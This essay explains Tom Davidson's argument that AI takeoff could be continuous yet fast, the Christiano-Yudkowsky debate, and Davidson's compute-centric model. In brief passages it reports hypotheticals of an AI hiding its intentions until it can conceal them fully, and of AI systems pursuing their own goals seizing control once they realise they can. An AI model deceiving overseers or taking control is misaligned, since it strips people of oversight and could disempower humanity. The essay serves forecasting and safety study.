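# "Continuous doesn't mean slow": Tom Davidson's argument about the speed of AI takeoff

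## What the post argues

In "Continuous doesn't mean slow", a short essay published in April 2023, Tom Davidson argues that AI could go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in less than a year without any sudden leap, with each system only somewhat better than the one before. His reason is that training a large AI system takes so much computing power that the same machines can then run a huge number of copies of it. A company whose AI could do its researchers' jobs would therefore gain a research workforce about 100,000 times the size of its human one, and Davidson expects such a workforce to improve AI much faster than people do.

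"Continuous doesn't mean slow" appeared on *Planned Obsolescence*, a blog about the future of AI that occasionally takes guest posts. The audio version is dated 12 April 2023, and the text also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. Davidson was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, working on how AI might speed up its own development, and has since moved to Forethought, a research group. The blog is run by Ajeya Cotra, who was Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, and the journalist Kelsey Piper. When they launched it, they explained that much of their thinking was either unwritten or buried in long technical reports, and that they wanted to reach a broader audience than the specialist forums. Davidson's post likewise presented to a broader audience the ideas in a long report on the speed of AI progress,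 which Davidson had released in January 2023.

### Jumps and steepness

Researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, but they define its start and end differently. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that the classic measure, which comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time from AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as a person in all areas) to superintelligence. Cotra adds that both terms are hard to define precisely.

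People often describe a takeoff as "gradual" or "sudden", but these words mix up whether progress jumps with how steeply it climbs in calendar time. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a LessWrong essay, also distinguished discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous, and noted that people often confuse the two. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes speed as how quickly AI becomes superintelligent and continuity as a measure of surprise.

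A discontinuity is a jump worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. Researchers often require more than ten years' worth at once. If a measure of capability had been doubling every year, a new system would have to score more than 1,024 times as high as its predecessor (ten doublings) to qualify.

Now suppose that capability doubles in 12 months, then again in 6, then in 3, then in 1.5. The four doublings take 22.5 months and leave capability 16 times higher than at the start. At the pace of the first doubling, that gain would have taken four years. Yet capability never jumps. These points all lie on a smooth curve, where capability after t months is 24/(24 − t) times its starting level. The growth rate at month 22.5 is 16 times the rate at the start. If the pattern continued, capability would double an unlimited number of times before month 24. That is physically impossible, so some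 limit would flatten the curve first, but until then the curve can be both smooth and nearly vertical.

Takeoff could also be discontinuous but slow. A lab could stumble on a technique worth twelve years of progress and then spend thirty years failing to improve on it.

*Continuity Assumptions*, another essay from the same circle of forums, argues that when progress is continuous, overseers can notice important measures steepening and then slow down or pause, which a discontinuous jump would not allow. The steeper the progress, the less this opportunity helps. In the example above, if an overseer noticed the acceleration at month 18 and took five months to act, capability would rise another sixfold in the meantime.

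### From one model to a workforce

Davidson's argument runs in four steps:

1. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it.
2. Once training ends, the chips that did the training can run a very large number of copies.
3. If each copy matches one of the lab's researchers, the lab's research workforce grows about 100,000-fold.
4. The larger workforce speeds up AI progress. Each new system is still only somewhat better than the last, but the systems arrive closer together.

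Training a language model takes more computation than running it. Engineers measure both in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it handles text in tokens, pieces somewhat shorter than a word on average. To process one token, a standard model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so running it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter per token. Training therefore takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP in total.

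The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any particular system. They are based on the assumptions that training lasts 100 days and that the chips run copies of the model as efficiently as they train it.

| | Example model | Ten times the parameters and data |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Training tokens | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP |
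| Speed of the chips | 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second | 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP per second |
| Cost of running, per token | 2 × 10^12 FLOP | 2 × 10^13 FLOP |
| Output of the same chips | 7 million tokens per second | 70 million tokens per second |
| Copies at 10 tokens per second each | 700,000 | 7 million |

The larger model needs ten times as much compute per token, but the chips that trained it can run ten times as many copies, because the number of parameters cancels out. Dividing the chips' speed (6 × parameters × training tokens ÷ training time) by the compute needed to run the model per token (2 × parameters) leaves 3 × training tokens ÷ training time. In the 100 days after training, the chips could therefore generate three times as much text as the model was trained on, whatever its size. Labs usually train bigger models on more data as well, so the potential workforce tends to grow with each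 generation.

Some of the simplifications make the result too high. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train, and a lab cannot use all of them to run copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that chips running AI researchers are not available to train the next model. Other simplifications make the result too low. Ten tokens a second is several times faster than a person speaks, and a copy can work all 168 hours of the week.

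Davidson's own calculation, which the blogger Scott Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, starts from a much larger system. It assumes that training AGI takes 10^32 FLOP with 2020's algorithms and lasts four months. The lab then uses only a tenth of that computing power to run AI researchers, each of which needs 10^16 FLOP per second, so it can run about 100 million of them. For a lab with 1,000 human researchers, that would be a 100,000-fold increase.

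Other forecasters have reached large numbers by similar routes. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* discusses a forecast by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who expected that by 2030 it would be feasible to run at least a million copies of a leading model, each working five times as fast as a human. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI already had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, though at that time only for a narrow set of tasks. Epoch AI also estimated that an hour of debugging that costs $50 to $100 from a software engineer would cost $1 to $10 from GPT-5, if the model could do the job. Davidson's argument is therefore firmer on the number of copies than on the condition that each copy can replace a researcher.

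### Why the workforce need not arrive as a jump

A lab that multiplies its staff 100,000-fold in a matter of weeks would have gone through a discontinuity if AI had contributed nothing to research until the day it could do everything. Cotra had argued against that picture in a post on Planned Obsolescence shortly before Davidson's. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" that begins once a machine surpasses people at every intellectual task, including the design of machines. Popular accounts since then have tended to imagine that humans do all the research until a superintelligence takes over all of it. Cotra found this too all-or-nothing, because researchers were already handing small tasks to models such as GPT-4. Each generation of models would take over more of the work and so bring the next generation sooner.

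Davidson expected the same order of events, and described it in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *How quickly AI could transform the world*. First, AI would make the people who work on AI perhaps five times as productive. Not long afterwards, it would be able to do everything that the staff of companies like OpenAI and DeepMind then did, at least in jobs that people can do remotely. On this account, AI is already doing most of the research by the time it can replace the last human researcher, and progress has been speeding up for a while.

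Cotra's evidence in 2023 was anecdotal. One researcher Cotra knew had put off coding tasks for six hours because ChatGPT was down. Fortune (2026) has since reported that by mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing power a day to run AI agents, and that researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began tracking it. Spending on agents measures how much work people delegate, but not how much faster AI improves as a result. Still, it fits a steady handover better than a switch from no AI labour to only AI labour.

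### "Under a year" and "a few years"

Two lengths of time come up in discussions of Davidson's work, and they cover different stretches of progress.

The "under a year" period runs from when AI can replace a lab's research staff to superintelligence, which Davidson defines as AI that very significantly surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Cotra later gave a precise test for the starting point in Planned Obsolescence, which is whether the leading AI company's progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25% if it fired its entire technical staff. In the passages that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Davidson's best guess for the time from AGI to superintelligence is 1 to 12 months.

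The period of "a few years" starts much earlier, with AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ends with AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's model estimates that this takes about three years. In *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger niplav judged the takeoff Davidson forecasts to be quite fast, even if not very discontinuous.

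The shorter figure depends on how much a vast workforce would speed up research. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk from September 2023, Davidson suggested that AI software might progress ten times as fast once AI could fully automate AI research, but warned that bottlenecks might prevent this. Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software was already doubling about once a year. At ten times that pace, it would double every five weeks, or ten times in a year, for a roughly thousandfold gain. A decade of progress at the old rate would count as a discontinuity if it came in a single step, but here it would come in ten steps, each equal to a year of progress at the old rate.

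A tenfold speed-up is modest next to a 100,000-fold increase in researchers. It allows for very poor returns on extra staff, with research going only about 58% faster each time the workforce grows tenfold. Davidson also gives a more optimistic calculation. It assumes that 20,000 people now double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which makes 40,000 researcher-years per doubling, and that doublings become 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives. The next doubling would then take 4 million researcher-years. 100 million AIs could do that work in about two weeks, though Davidson allows about a month. The calculation also assumes that the AIs can divide the work without getting in one another's way.

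Even a steady tenfold pace would produce a decade of progress in a year. Whether the pace would then keep rising, as in the example of ever-shorter doublings, is a separate question. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* discusses the initial speed-up when AI takes over research and any acceleration that follows under separate headings.

### Alexander's correction

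Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was among those who had called gradual AI progress "slow takeoff". The researcher Paul Christiano had defined slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Alexander had explained this definition in an earlier essay, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, where he noted that world output currently takes about 25 years to double. So even the "slow" case involved growth about six times as fast as today's.

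In June 2023 Alexander returned to the subject in an essay on Astral Codex Ten and called the label a mistake. The essay opens by observing that Mount Everest's face is continuous, in that no point on it is much higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but nobody sensible would want to ski down it. Alexander offered a detailed account of Davidson's report as "penance". Alexander remarked that the forecast of three years for AI to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to 100% would be less worrying if it were certain that AI could not already do 20%.

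Alexander also found the old labels odd, because until the sudden jump in a "fast" takeoff, AI is always more capable in the "slow" one. Researchers in the slow takeoff have AI's help from early on, a little at first and then a lot, while in the fast one humans do all the research until an insight sends capability straight up. Alexander added in a footnote that if a great insight does lie ahead, a field in which AI shares the work will reach it sooner than one that relies on humans alone.

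## Where the argument stands between Christiano and Yudkowsky

The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long argued over whether takeoff will be "slow" or "fast", the labels Alexander came to regret. Christiano expects AI to change the world in a series of steps, each larger than the last. Yudkowsky, who argued for a very fast takeoff against the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, expects little visible change and then a catastrophe. Davidson agrees with Christiano that progress will be continuous, but thinks it could be far faster than "slow" suggests.

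### Weaker versions come first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of a technology first, because it is easier to build. He expects a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI to bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great, so developers would have a strong reason to build it as soon as they could.

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in a written chat in September 2021 and published the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). They quote a passage that makes the argument in terms of money. If a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much for an AI that would only transform it. AI should therefore have enormous effects before it has overwhelming ones.

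This leads to Christiano's test, that world output will double within four years before it first doubles within one. The four-year doubling has to finish first, because any one-year doubling would also fall within a four-year period in which output doubled. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

Output that doubles in 25 years, roughly the current pace, grows by 2.8% a year, while output that doubles in four years grows by 19%. The highest recent rate Christiano found during the chat was 5.5%, for 2006–2007, which would double output in 13 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is therefore faster than any growth on record. It also isn't slow by Bostrom's definitions, which AI Impacts summarises as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one.

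An economy can pass Christiano's test and still leave people little time to adjust. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, doublings of four, two and one years would fit into seven years. Christiano also wasn't certain that the economy would pass, and gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance, according to Astral Codex Ten. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were close to that, with 69% on the slow side after the debate.

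Christiano doesn't think self-improving AI changes the picture much. He argued in the chat that AI will at some point make people and machines together twice as good at improving AI. The pace might double again six months later, and again three months after that. But AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, not once it can double its abilities in ten seconds. Christiano expected AI at that crossover to take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as impactful. If a system could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier another system could have done so in a month, and would have.

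### Smooth curves and sudden consequences

Yudkowsky accepts that powerful AI will have precursors, but he rejects the assumption that a system with 95% of the technology must have at least 10% of the impact. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those prototypes did not fly 80% slower. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but it was of no use in that state.

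The reactor's behaviour depends on the neutron multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. Yudkowsky compares factors of 0.999 and 1.001. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, a reactor with the lower factor has practically none left after 10,000 generations, while a reactor with the higher factor has about 22 million. A 0.2% increase in the factor, with no jump in the design, is enough to turn a reaction that dies out into a runaway one. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could have a similar threshold.

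Alexander was not sure the comparison works. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that AI has no obvious equivalent of neutron loss, so any system that can consistently improve its own intelligence is "critical" in some sense. The pace then depends on whether the system gets smarter faster than the remaining discoveries get harder.

Yudkowsky also points to human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as people but have not developed advanced technology. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so some simple changes that would have helped enormously went unused. He argues that AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and would adopt such changes early. Yudkowsky grants that this could alter the curve, but insists the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce a great many abilities at once.

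Yudkowsky's most awkward objection for believers in continuity is that, whatever happens, there will be "some way to look over the development history" and find systems that foreshadowed the final one. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, its makers get a paper into a third-tier journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. A historian could later draw one smooth curve through both years, but that would be little help to people who had lived through the second without knowing what to measure.

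Christiano replied by challenging Yudkowsky to name something else if he disliked benchmarks. It could be the money people pay for AI or the jobs it does, and Christiano would predict gradual change in that too.

Yudkowsky doubts that these measures would give a warning. Regulators can delay a working product for years, so a company that had the technology for a true self-driving car might not win approval until after the world had ended. An AI that could hide 95% of its intentions would also have good reason to wait until it could hide all of them. He therefore expects world output to grow at about 5% a year until the day everyone dies. This forecast can't be distinguished from a forecast of no takeoff until it is too late to check, and the two men spent much of the chat looking unsuccessfully for a bet that would separate their views.

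### AlphaGo and methods that start out worse

Christiano and Yudkowsky also argued about a past case, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016. Yudkowsky noted that it added only a little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in Go performance. Christiano thought the trend had already been weak. Individual programmers had built the best earlier programs, and then a large lab put a team and far more resources into the problem. Even so, he estimated the jump at only a few years' worth of progress.

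Christiano thought nobody could repeat this in a field that had absorbed trillions of dollars. He estimated that spending on AI research was around $10 billion a year in 2021, and he expected it to rise enormously before AI became overwhelming. But he said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if investors went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky replied that people in a crowded field can still neglect some approaches. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, companies were spending billions on better software, but no comparable team with such hardware was trying to build a system just like it. A decisive AI could likewise start as an odd prototype outside the areas getting most of the money.

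Christiano saw one way a newcomer could win by a wide margin, which was to improve faster than everyone else. The outcome then depends largely on whether people adopt the new method only once it is far ahead or while it is still slightly worse than what they have, which Christiano thought more likely.

Suppose an established method doubles in performance every year, while a new one starts out eight times worse but doubles every three months. After a year the two are level, so the best available performance doesn't jump. From then on, however, it doubles four times a year instead of once. Christiano's reply is therefore a good argument that progress will be continuous, but it does little to show that progress will be slow.

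Readers of the dialogue raised a further difficulty. Few people invest in a method while it is worse than the alternatives, so many easy improvements are still available when investment increases. Early cars were poor substitutes for horses for a long time, but that didn't help horse businesses once cars became good.

The 2020 LessWrong essay on discontinuous progress suggests sorting these examples by cause. It traces past jumps either to a small research effort, as with the first aircraft, or to a physical threshold, as with nuclear weapons. Heavy investment in AI makes a jump of the first kind less likely but doesn't rule out one caused by a physical threshold.

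### What Davidson accepts

In the LessWrong post that accompanied his report, Davidson writes that Christiano's essay does a good job of arguing that takeoff is likely to be continuous, and that it also claims takeoff will probably be slow. Davidson accepts the first claim. On the second, he stresses that takeoff "could be continuous but still be pretty fast".

Christiano and Davidson disagree less than it seems, because they are timing different periods. Christiano's test concerns the world economy before AI becomes overwhelming, while Davidson's "under a year" starts when AI can already do the work of a lab's researchers. Output could double over four years as weaker systems spread, and AI could then go from human-level to superintelligence within months. Christiano himself has said that people in AI safety broadly agree that progress would be very rapid by the time AI reached human level,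 and mostly disagree about what happens before then. His view and Davidson's conflict only if the period before human-level AI is also short, a possibility Davidson takes seriously in his report.

Davidson concedes to Yudkowsky that there could be little economic sign of dangerous AI before it arrives. He separates the growth of AI's abilities from the growth of its impact, which depends on how people deploy it. In his post he gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it became able to disempower humanity. If AI systems were pursuing goals of their own, their impact could rise very suddenly once they collectively realised they could take control, because human caution and regulation would have limited it until then. This is close to Yudkowsky's scenario but doesn't require a jump in ability.

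Others had separated continuity from slowness before Davidson. In 2018, Christiano described AI as another, faster step in growth that was already accelerating. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, an earlier LessWrong post, defined a continuous takeoff as one roughly in line with what people would have expected from past progress, which sets no minimum length. The 2020 essay drew the distinction explicitly, pointing out that the old argument about self-improving AI shows only that progress will be rapid once AI reaches human level. Predicting a jump as well requires a separate reason to expect a threshold. Davidson added a mechanism, the AI research workforce, and tried to put numbers on it.

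### Warning and rivals

People cared about the labels because each seemed to have its own practical consequences. In a slow takeoff, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the danger becomes obvious before it becomes extreme. Researchers can test AI that is slightly below human level, governments have time to act, and many competing companies and states shape the outcome. In a fast takeoff, there is little warning, and whoever builds the AI first controls what happens next.

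If takeoff is continuous but fast, these consequences need not occur together. There would be weaker systems to learn from, as Christiano expects, but perhaps only for months. They would serve as a warning only if people recognised what they were seeing quickly enough, and Yudkowsky is pessimistic about this. He pointed to Covid-19, which arrived in fairly predictable waves, yet rich countries did not build many more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses.

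It is equally unclear whether rivals would keep up. Christiano thought it would be hard for any company to pull ahead once the industry was investing hundreds of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky answered that the chipmaker TSMC held a lead even though its competitors were spending billions. Faster progress also means that a lab with the same delay is further behind. At the tenfold pace that Davidson has suggested for automated research, a lab six months behind the leader would be missing five years of progress at the old rate. The leader could therefore be far out of reach even if every lab's progress were continuous.

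A gradual takeoff isn't necessarily safer, either. Alexander ended his account of the debate with the view of the LessWrong commenter Raemon, who found Christiano's world potentially more frightening than Yudkowsky's. When partial breakthroughs keep changing the situation, nobody can assume that a careful plan will still fit by the time they carry it out.

### A new case for a sudden takeoff

Many AI safety researchers now consider Yudkowsky's original scenario very unlikely, but Steven Byrnes defends something close to it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He doesn't expect large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, ever to reach superintelligence. He expects researchers to find a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's.

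Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning system. The design for the whole brain fits into a small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people learned to farm, do science and build rockets with the same brain. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet.

From this he guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take about one consumer gaming chip. He also estimates that once the new approach did anything impressive, it might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027*, he says, allows millions of person-years for the same gap. Takeoff could then be extremely sharp even if the AI never improved itself.

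In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes addresses the Christiano-style objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs like this are rare in highly profitable technologies, but offers Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases as exceptions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that remains unproven despite a million-dollar prize, and argues that a proof can be elegant in hindsight and still take a lot of work to discover. He expects language models to help in the search for a new approach only as research tools, like Google.

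A critic replied in the comments that the new approach would itself have weaker versions, which developers would combine with language models and run on huge clusters long before a gaming chip was enough. The critic expected a system on a much larger cluster to be automating big parts of AI research more than a year before that point. The critic also argued that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick development. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but it took years of research to get them this far. The critic gave about a 3% chance that a small team would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks with less computing power than 32 high-end AI chips. The critic also saw the surge of investment in AI as modest evidence for a slower takeoff, since Yudkowsky's view had not predicted it.

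Byrnes answered that a weak version may well come first, but that it won't do anything language models can't until the work is nearly finished. Neither side can settle this by citing the brain. Evolution must have built it through changes that were each useful, which suggests a gradual path. But if engineers copy a finished steam engine piece by piece, it may do nothing until they add the last piece.

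If Byrnes is right, training would be cheap, and Davidson's argument from the cost of training would no longer apply. The AI workforce could still appear, because Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips by then to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems.

### Fast, slow or not at all

In a later Planned Obsolescence post, "Not all short timelines are created equal", Cotra moves the comparison from the economy to physical technology. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop things like batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year.

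On the fast view, AI takes months to improve its own software until it is vastly superhuman. Physical technology barely changes during that time, then makes centuries of progress in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI can't start such a feedback loop until machines have also taken over the physical work behind it, such as making chips. People would see more signs beforehand, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years of science being automated.

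Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect neither, and instead think that AI able to automate research would speed it up modestly or merely prevent a slowdown that was otherwise coming. Some of them expect AGI quite soon, which makes their disagreement with Davidson easy to miss. They may accept his starting point but reject almost everything he thinks would follow.

She adds in a footnote that a graph of AI's cognitive abilities would look different from her graph of physical technology. Even on the fast view, it would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029. People outside the AI companies could experience this rise as a sudden break, even if the companies' own measurements showed it was continuous.

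## The model behind the claim

Davidson bases his estimates of takeoff speed on an economic model, described in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The model treats takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is the effective FLOP gap, or how many times more effective compute it takes to train 100%-AI than 20%-AI. The speed is how quickly the effective compute in the largest training run grows. His best guess for the gap is 10,000, and the model's median time to cross it is about three years.

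### What the model adds to Bio Anchors

The report extends Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra used trends in machine learning and comparisons with biological systems to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. The estimate assumes algorithms from 2020. Later algorithms get more out of each operation, so once algorithms are ten times as efficient as in 2020, a training run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 10^27 FLOP of effective compute.

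Three quantities multiply together to give the total:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

*Takeoff speeds report*, the detailed document behind Davidson's summary, takes Cotra's median estimate of 10^35 FLOP for transformative AI and raises it to 10^36 for AGI, which Davidson considers harder to build. The largest public training run as of mid-2022 had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

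In Bio Anchors, hardware and algorithms improve at a steady rate until they near a ceiling. In Davidson's model, they improve because people pay for research, and each improvement takes more work to find than the last. AI also does part of the research before it can do all of it, so progress speeds up on the way to AGI. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the model on a website where visitors can change the inputs.

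### How research becomes progress

In its simplest form, the research equation is:

A = k × R^r

Here A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, R is all the research effort to date, and k is a constant that sets the units. The exponent r measures the returns to research. Each time R doubles, A doubles r times. Davidson uses the same equation for hardware, with FLOP per dollar in place of A.

He estimated r by comparing past progress with past effort. From 2006 to 2022, the FLOP a dollar buys on graphics chips grew at 28% a year, while cumulative hardware research grew at 5.4%, which gives an r of 5.2. The data for algorithms were much poorer. Efficiency on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, had grown at 52% a year and research effort in computer vision at about 20%, for an r of roughly 2.5. Davidson halved this to 1.25 because Cotra had argued that researchers improve faster on a benchmark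 they can measure progress against than on something nobody has built yet.

With an r of 1.25, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 74% more research than the one before. Progress can still accelerate once AI does the research, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Suppose 1,000 AIs take a year to double R. Algorithms are then 2.4 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2,400 AIs. Doubling R again takes twice as much work, but 2,400 AIs finish it in ten months. If r were 0.8, the chips could run only about 1,740 AIs, which would take almost 14 months.

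With a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Davidson's simulations drew r for algorithms from a range of 0.8 to 5, so they include both outcomes.

AI also helps before it can replace everyone. If it takes over a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies the work done by 1/(1 − x). Running far more AIs than the people they replaced raises output further, but the tasks that still need humans limit the gain. Davidson's best guess for the upper limit is 1/(1 − x)^3. Automating 20% of the tasks would multiply research work by 1.25 to 2, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64.

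### How wide the gap might be

Davidson thought the gap between 20%-AI and AGI could plausibly be anywhere from tenfold to 100-million-fold. His best guess was 10,000-fold, so if AGI requires 10^36 FLOP, 20%-AI requires 10^32.

The main reason to expect a wide gap is that AI's ability relative to people's varies greatly from task to task. AI does well where training data is plentiful, where memorising a lot of information helps, or where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. It may therefore be able to automate a fifth of the economy's cognitive work long before it can automate the rest.

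The compute needed for training also varies enormously between tasks. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, had about as many parameters as OpenAI's first GPT language model but took roughly 20,000 times as much compute to train. If some jobs require training like AlphaStar's, the gap could be very wide.

Evidence from brains points to a narrow gap. *Takeoff speeds report* estimates from studies of brain volume that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. Davidson extrapolates this "heroically", as he puts it in the summary, to a brain ten times as large, which would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. Making an AI model ten times as large, with ten times the data, takes 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be only a factor of 100 in compute. But this estimate puts intelligence on a single scale, and a machine's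 abilities can be very uneven. A pocket calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which few people can do in their heads, but it can do little besides arithmetic.

The gap could also be narrow because automating part of a job is awkward. An AI that writes presentations from a carefully formatted plan doesn't save much time if someone has to prepare the plan. Companies might then find few profitable uses for AI until it could do nearly the whole job, and 20%-AI would arrive only shortly before 100%-AI.

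### Crossing it

The time needed to cross the gap is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effective compute. For a gap of 10,000:

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 8.0 |
| 5-fold | 5.7 |
| 20-fold | 3.1 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 |

The top row is Davidson's rough estimate for human investment without help from AI. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the post accompanying the report, he expected growth of more than fivefold a year between 20%-AI and 100%-AI, and thought it could reach a hundredfold.

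Part of that growth would come from using more of the world's chips for a single training run. Davidson estimated that in 2022 a lab could in principle have gathered enough chips for a run 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as any so far. He expected that multiple to fall to between 10 and 100 by 2030 as ordinary training runs grew. In the model, investors "wake up" to AI's potential once it can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. The share of the world's chips used in the largest run then roughly triples every year until it reaches a limit. If the gap is only 100, a rush for chips could cover most of it, and many of the model's fastest takeoffs happen this way. Scaling up early therefore makes a very fast takeoff less likely, because it leaves less room for a rush later.

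A more careful simulation of human investment lengthened the estimate from 8 years to about 12. Letting AI automate research and the wider economy then cut it to 5 years. Davidson and Epoch AI then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, and the median fell to 2.9 years. The typical gap in those runs was about 2,000, because they discarded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development. In many runs, AI research was also easier to automate than other work.

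A tenth of the simulated takeoffs lasted less than 0.8 years, and another tenth lasted more than 12.5 years. Davidson's own distribution was wider, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20. Leaving aside sudden jumps, he put about 15% on a takeoff of under one year and 60% on one of under five. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within a year of AGI unless people deliberately slowed down. He said his probabilities were "still massively in flux".

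### Continuity goes in, speed comes out

The simulation matches each level of effective compute to a share of tasks that AI can perform. That share rises gradually as compute grows, so no single discovery in the model can take AI from 20% of tasks to 100%. Davidson lists this among the model's assumptions. He estimated about a 6% chance of a substantial discontinuity around the human range. His probability of a takeoff of under a year was about ten percentage points higher than the model's, mainly because of possible jumps.

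The model therefore can't be evidence that progress will be smooth, and it gives someone who expects a hidden threshold, as Yudkowsky does, no reason to change their mind. It does support the post's other claim, that smooth progress could be fast, by calculating how fast from assumptions that anyone can inspect and change. That support is partly indirect, because the simulations mostly cover the years before AGI, while the post's "under a year" refers to the period after it. For that period, Davidson relies on the same research equation, with the vast AI workforce doing the research.

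Surprisingly, a slower takeoff in the model brings AGI sooner if the compute needed for AGI stays the same, because 20%-AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up AI development. In Davidson's experiments with the model, making takeoff two years shorter delayed 100%-AI by three years. This assumes that only the gap changes. In reality, whatever slowed takeoff, such as a shortage of good data, could easily delay AGI as well.

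### Ability before impact

Both milestones refer to what AI *could* readily automate. By "readily", Davidson means that organisations could profitably use AI for a task within a year if they made it a priority. World output was about $100 trillion a year when he wrote, and roughly half of that paid for human labour. So 20%-AI could add around $10 trillion a year, but only if people used it wherever it was profitable.

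Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years. But he thought that if AI remained under human control, its actual use might take around ten years to spread from 20% of tasks to more than 95%. The model leaves out this delay. In its median results, world output is doubling every 0.7 years by the year before full automation, which Davidson considers too fast because of the omission.

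Davidson expects much less delay in adopting AI for AI research. Labs know the work well, face fewer regulations there, and don't have to win over customers. Slow adoption by hospitals or law firms would therefore do little to stop AI from speeding up its own development. AI could improve a great deal before most of the economy had changed.

### Disputes over the inputs

Trent Kannegieter offered five arguments for later dates in *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*. One concerns how researchers get in each other's way and repeat each other's work when more of them work at the same time. The model accounts for this by raising the amount of research done in a year to a power below one. Kannegieter found that lowering this exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about five years from the model's best guess of 2040.

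The exponent matters even more for the post. At 0.7, a workforce 100,000 times as large would do research about 3,200 times as fast, if nothing else held it back. At 0.1, it would be only 3.2 times as fast, and a decade's progress would take more than three years. The tenfold speed-up Davidson has suggested corresponds to an exponent of 0.2, much closer to Kannegieter's pessimistic case than to the model's default. However, *Takeoff speeds report* points out that anyone who lowers the exponent also has to raise r, or the model no longer fits the historical record. The product of the two determines whether software progress can keep accelerating, and past data constrain that product directly.

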